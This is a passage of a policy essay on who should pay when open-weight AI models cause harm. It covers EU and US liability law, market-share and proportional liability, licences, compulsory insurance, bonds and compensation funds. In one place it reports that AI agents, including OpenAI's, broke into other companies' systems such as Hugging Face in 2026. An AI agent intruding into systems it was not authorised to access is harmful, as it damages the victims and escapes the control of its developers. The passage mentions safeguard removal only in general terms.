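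This is a good argument for combining liability with testing where harms are traceable. With downloaded weights, a developer's liability is limited both by its ability to pay and by victims' ability to trace harm to its model. If almost no victim can do so, the combination leaves little more than the test, which Guerreiro and colleagues find insufficient on its own. A regulator would then need a stricter test than their result suggests, or some other way to make developers bear the cost.

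### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new directive on liability for defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, including models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.3. A company that builds a new app on one of these models after that date will be liable for the app under the new rules.

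The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product whether or not they were careless. It expressly treats software as a product. According to its explanatory recitals, this applies whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, and a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, and neither is "the mere source code of software". The directive does not mention model weights. A court could compare them to information, since a file of numbers does nothing until a program runs it, but it seems more likely to treat them as a component, a term that includes intangible items.

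A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Lacking a legally required means of keeping logs counts as breaking a rule.
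- Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A victim of an AI system does not have to explain how the system works.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They would help the family of the heart attack patient whom the clinic's app told to rest at home, because the app's maker can disclose its logs and the developer of the underlying model can disclose its test results. But a defendant has to disclose only the evidence it has, and a developer has no logs from private copies of its model. The presumptions also make it easier to prove that a particular model was defective, but they don't help a victim find out which model a criminal used.

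### Modified and non-commercial models

Under the new directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. This rule covers a start-up that fine-tunes a model and sells it, but not a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result for free, because the directive applies only to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". The original developer also has a defence if it can show that the defect probably arose after release. The victim could reply that safeguards anyone can remove in minutes were defective from the start. That argument seems reasonable, but no court has had the chance to rule on it under the directive.

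The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. A company can supply software commercially even if it gives it away for free, so Alibaba and Meta, which publish weights as part of their business, would probably be covered. A university group probably would not. If a company builds a volunteer's model into a product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the volunteer isn't. This is sensible because the company chose the model, earns money from it and can test it before selling the product.

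Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Companies cannot claim at all.

| What happens | Who would probably have to pay under the directive |
|---|---|
| A commercial app built on a company's open weights gives advice that kills a patient | The app's maker, and the model's developer if the model was defective |
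| The same app uses a volunteer's free model | The app's maker |
| A hobbyist removes a model's safeguards, and a stranger uses the copy to injure someone | Possibly nobody, unless the original model was already defective |
| A fraudster uses a private copy to empty a pensioner's bank account | Nobody, because the loss is purely financial |
| A criminal uses a private copy to shut down a factory | Nobody, because the victim is a company |

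National law may still provide a claim in the last three cases, usually against the person who caused the harm. The directive therefore works well for accidents with commercial products but poorly for deliberate misuse, which is the main worry about open weights. It also ends most claims ten years after a product reaches the market, although people can keep using a downloaded model for longer.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

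In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more of these cases. It dealt with claims based on fault, which could have included financial losses and discrimination where national law allowed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the burden of proof for victims, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it did not expect governments to agree, and formally withdrew it that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Claims based on fault now depend on the law of each member state, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out.

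The idea of an EU law on AI liability has returned since AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, including how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies behind one system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in a European Parliament debate on October 22. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for victims, because the Act lets authorities fine companies but does not compensate anyone.

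Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. His suggestion came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators could trace those agents to their developer, but a liability law for autonomous attacks would be less effective against an agent running on a stranger's server.

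### American cases and bills

The best-known American lawsuits involve hosted chatbots, and they show how much a victim's family can prove when records exist. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in California after finding months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

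If he had used a private copy of an open model, his parents might still have found the conversations on his phone. But no company would have flagged his messages, and the developer could have argued that it could not have known about them. No American court appears to have made a developer pay for harm that a stranger did with downloaded weights. Courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a crime someone else chose to commit.

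One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that substantially modified a system it deploys could also be liable as a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, provided the developers publish how the models work and where they fail. Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse when this Congress ends.

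### Safe harbours for open-weight developers

The RISE Act is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects companies that follow NIST's risk management framework, and it does not hold a developer responsible merely because someone else used its system for a prohibited purpose. This second protection matters most to open-weight developers, but it covers only penalties under the Texas law, not lawsuits by injured people.

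The term "safe harbour" can also refer to protection from antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes such protection so that leading laboratories could cooperate against security threats and model theft. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The proposal would probably lead to more open-weight releases, but it would not change who pays when a released model causes harm.

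The case for protecting open-weight developers from injury claims is much the same as the case for not requiring them to monitor private copies. Protection could depend on steps the developer can take before release, such as having an independent laboratory run a worst-case test, and steps it can take afterwards, such as acting on credible warnings.

There are three serious objections to a safe harbour. First, if the developer is protected and nobody can find the user, the victim gets nothing. Second, conditions written into law go out of date, and a developer that meets them has no reason to look for better precautions. Third, the protection may not be attractive enough. At a detection probability of 1%, the company in the earlier table expects to pay at most $5 million in liability, so it would not spend $20 million on tests to avoid it. Developers may be willing to spend more than their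 expected liability to avoid one enormous judgment, but a safe harbour is still worth most to those who are easiest to sue. It would be better to make the tests compulsory for powerful models and offer the protection mainly to small developers.

### When any of several models could be responsible

Shavell points out that the usual 50% threshold for civil claims can remove the incentive to be careful. A company that knows the probability it caused a given harm will always be below 50% also knows it will never have to pay.

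The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not establish which of them had supplied her mother. The court let her sue several manufacturers that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Under this approach, which became known as market-share liability, each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.

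Market-share liability worked for the drug DES because the manufacturers used the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the harm each had caused. Shavell notes that it distorts incentives when some products are safer than others. Suppose a careful developer's model accounts for 80% of use and a careless developer's for 20%, but the careless one causes eight times as much harm per task. The careless developer then causes two-thirds of the harm but pays for only a fifth of it. In 2001 New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because guns are not identical and their makers behave differently, and AI models differ from one another at least as much as guns do.

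Nobody can reliably measure market shares either. If Qwen and Llama were the only models on the market, a court that divided liability by downloads up to March 2026 would hold Alibaba responsible for about two-thirds of the harm and Meta for one-third. If the court counted exposed servers instead, Meta would have the larger share.

Liability is hard to assign when a model has many modified versions. Suppose a base model has 1,000 of them, and one, made by an anonymous hobbyist, does nearly all the damage. If a court treats each version as a separate product, the hobbyist owes the money and victims will never collect it. If it treats the whole family as one product, the base developer pays for what somebody else added. A merged model may belong to two families. A workable rule might make the base developer liable for harms that its own worst-case test showed, or should have shown, were easy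 to produce by modifying the model. Modifiers would be liable for harms from new capabilities they added.

There is a version of this approach that does not require identifying any individual case. Suppose a bank's customers suffer 100 frauds a month, and 125 a month after a model that writes convincing messages becomes available. The chance that the model was responsible for any one fraud is

25 ÷ 125 = 20%

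Suppose frauds rise from 100 to 125 after a model is released, and nobody can tell which ones involved the model. Under the usual rule, no victim can recover anything from the developer. Under proportional liability, the developer pays 20% of each loss, which adds up to the cost of the 25 extra frauds. Shavell shows that this can give the developer the same incentive as if courts knew exactly which losses the model caused. Courts would no longer have to trace each fraud to its cause, but they would need a good measure of how many the model added. Frauds might have risen because of a recession or a stolen customer list, and several models might have been released in the same month. A court could use this method for a large, well-recorded category of harm, but hardly for a single accident.

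### Licence terms that forbid misuse

Developers sometimes try to limit misuse through a model's licence. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, only 21.2% had a model card that mentioned an acceptable use policy, a list of things people may not do with the model. Standard permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 covered 61.4%.

Chae and colleagues give several reasons why a ban on misuse is hard to enforce even when there is one:

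- Users may not have agreed to it. American courts are often sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that nobody had to accept.
- It may conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights without restricting what they use the software for, and a separate policy that forbids certain uses contradicts it. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't refer to it.
- Open-source licences depend on copyright, and the law may not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, whereas an automated process sets the numbers in a model.
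- The developer seldom learns that anyone has broken the terms.

Enforcing the licence depends on the developer wanting to sue, but the developer has usually lost nothing itself, and the person who was harmed is not a party to the licence. The threat of being sued for breach of contract is also unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit fraud.

Licence terms are more useful against identifiable companies with something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will read them, and a hub can cite them when it removes a model. Chae and colleagues suggest writing the use policy into the licence and making people accept the terms before downloading. But a developer should not be able to use these terms to escape its responsibilities. Under the European directive, a warning does not make a defective product safe, and no contract can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person.

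### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can cover damages that a developer could not pay, but such a developer has little reason to buy enough of it voluntarily. Shavell explains that someone with $10,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 claim is mostly paying to insure losses he would never have had to bear. Governments therefore make drivers buy insurance, and they could require the same of developers. If the company in the earlier table had $2 billion of cover, full deterrence would be possible at a detection probability of 10% instead of 40%. This assumes that the policy pays the increased damages, and some American states do not allow insurance against punitive awards.

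Shavell finds compulsory insurance most attractive when insurers can observe what their customers do and charge careless ones more. If insurers can't, the requirement may make developers less careful, because they no longer fear losing their own money. An insurer of open weights could inspect worst-case tests, training data filters and security before release, but it could not observe use afterwards. It would therefore have to base the premium largely on what the developer did before release.

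To set premiums, insurers need data on how often claims arise and how much they cost. In the earlier example, ten reported incidents were consistent with either 20 actual harms or 1,000. If victims made ten claims of $1 million each, an insurer would be right to collect a little over $10 million in premiums in both cases, because it pays only for successful claims. But the true harm could be $20 million or $1 billion, so a low premium is not evidence that the model is safe. Better tracing could also multiply claims even if the model had not changed.

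Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict next year's total fairly well. A flaw in a popular base model, however, could affect thousands of products on the same day. If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim, and the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 140. If all 10,000 depend on the same model, and any failure would affect all of them, the average is still 100, but the insurer faces a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000.

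Some insurers have responded by leaving AI out of their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to almost any use of AI by the customer, while AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Meanwhile, specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering dedicated AI cover, mainly to businesses whose systems they can test. Insurers seem to be starting to cover supervised uses of AI while excluding other uses from ordinary policies.

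If a government made insurance compulsory for open-weight releases, every insurer might therefore refuse to sell it. The requirement would then amount to a ban imposed by insurers, who have no reason to consider the public benefits of openness. It makes more sense to start by requiring insurance of operators, such as the clinic and the maker of its app, because their records let an insurer learn from each claim.

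### Bonds

A developer could instead deposit money before release and get it back later if nothing went wrong. American regulators require mining companies to post such bonds to cover the cost of restoring the land, because a company may be bankrupt by the time its mine closes. A bond would likewise ensure that money was available if a developer disappeared after publishing its model's weights.

A bond is hardest on developers with little money. If a developer could otherwise earn 5% on its money, a $200 million bond would cost it $10 million a year. Shavell makes a similar criticism of minimum asset requirements, which can keep out people whose work would do more good than harm. It is also unclear when the state should return the money, because published weights remain in use, whereas a mine eventually closes.

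A bond for harm has the same weakness as liability, because the state can keep the money only if someone traces the harm to the model. A regulator could avoid this by tying the bond to a claim that anyone can test. Suppose a developer states that removing a model's safeguards against biological misuse would cost at least $100,000 in computing. The developer could forfeit part of the bond if an independent laboratory removed them for less within two years. The regulator would not have to observe users, and developers would have a reason not to exaggerate. The bond would not compensate anyone by itself, but the state could pay the forfeited money into a fund for victims.

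### Compensation funds

A compensation fund pays victims without first finding the person responsible. Britain has had one for road accidents, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, since 1946. It compensates people injured by uninsured drivers or by hit-and-run drivers who cannot be identified. Every company that sells motor insurance must belong to the bureau and contribute to its costs, so insured drivers fund this compensation through their premiums. If the bureau later finds the driver, it can try to recover the money.

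The organisers of a similar fund for AI would need a rough estimate of the total harm done by open models, but would not need to know which model caused each harm or who was using it. They could adjust the levy each year as claims arrived. If claims came to $300 million a year and administration to $30 million, and the companies paying the levy had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion from hosting models and renting out AI chips, the rate would be 0.33%. If the total turned out to be twice as high, the fund could raise the rate to 0.66% the next year, whereas an insurer that had made the same error could go bankrupt.

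Companies that publish weights often earn little from them directly, so the levy would have to fall mainly on hosts, cloud companies and chip suppliers. A levy on chips would reach even people who run models at home, because they have to buy the hardware. It would also fall on many people who do no harm, such as scientists who use the same chips to forecast the weather.

A flat levy gives developers little incentive to be careful. If a company pays 10% of the fund's income and spends $20 million on a precaution that prevents $50 million of claims, its contribution falls by only $5 million. The regulator could restore part of the incentive, using information available before release, by setting higher rates for developers whose models do badly in worst-case tests or who refuse to have them tested. The fund should also keep the right to sue anyone whom investigators later identify, as the Motor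 Insurers' Bureau does, so that other contributors don't have to pay for harm caused by a traceable developer.

The comparison with road accidents is flawed in an important way, because someone hit by a car knows a car was involved, whereas someone who lost money to a persuasive email may have no idea whether a person or a model wrote it. Even for road accidents, the bureau restricts claims for property damaged by unidentified vehicles, partly because such claims are easy to invent. An AI fund could concentrate on harms that clearly involve AI, such as fake intimate images of real people. Or it could cover every victim of one kind of attack, such as patients harmed when hackers shut down a hospital, regardless of whether the attackers had used a model. That would be simpler and fairer to victims, but AI companies would object, with some justification, to paying for attacks that did not involve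 their products.

Article 8 of the European Union's new product liability directive explicitly allows member states to use national schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", to compensate victims who get nothing under the directive because nobody is liable or the company is insolvent. It does not require member states to create such schemes. A scheme of this kind may be the only realistic source of compensation for someone injured by an anonymous user of a modified model.
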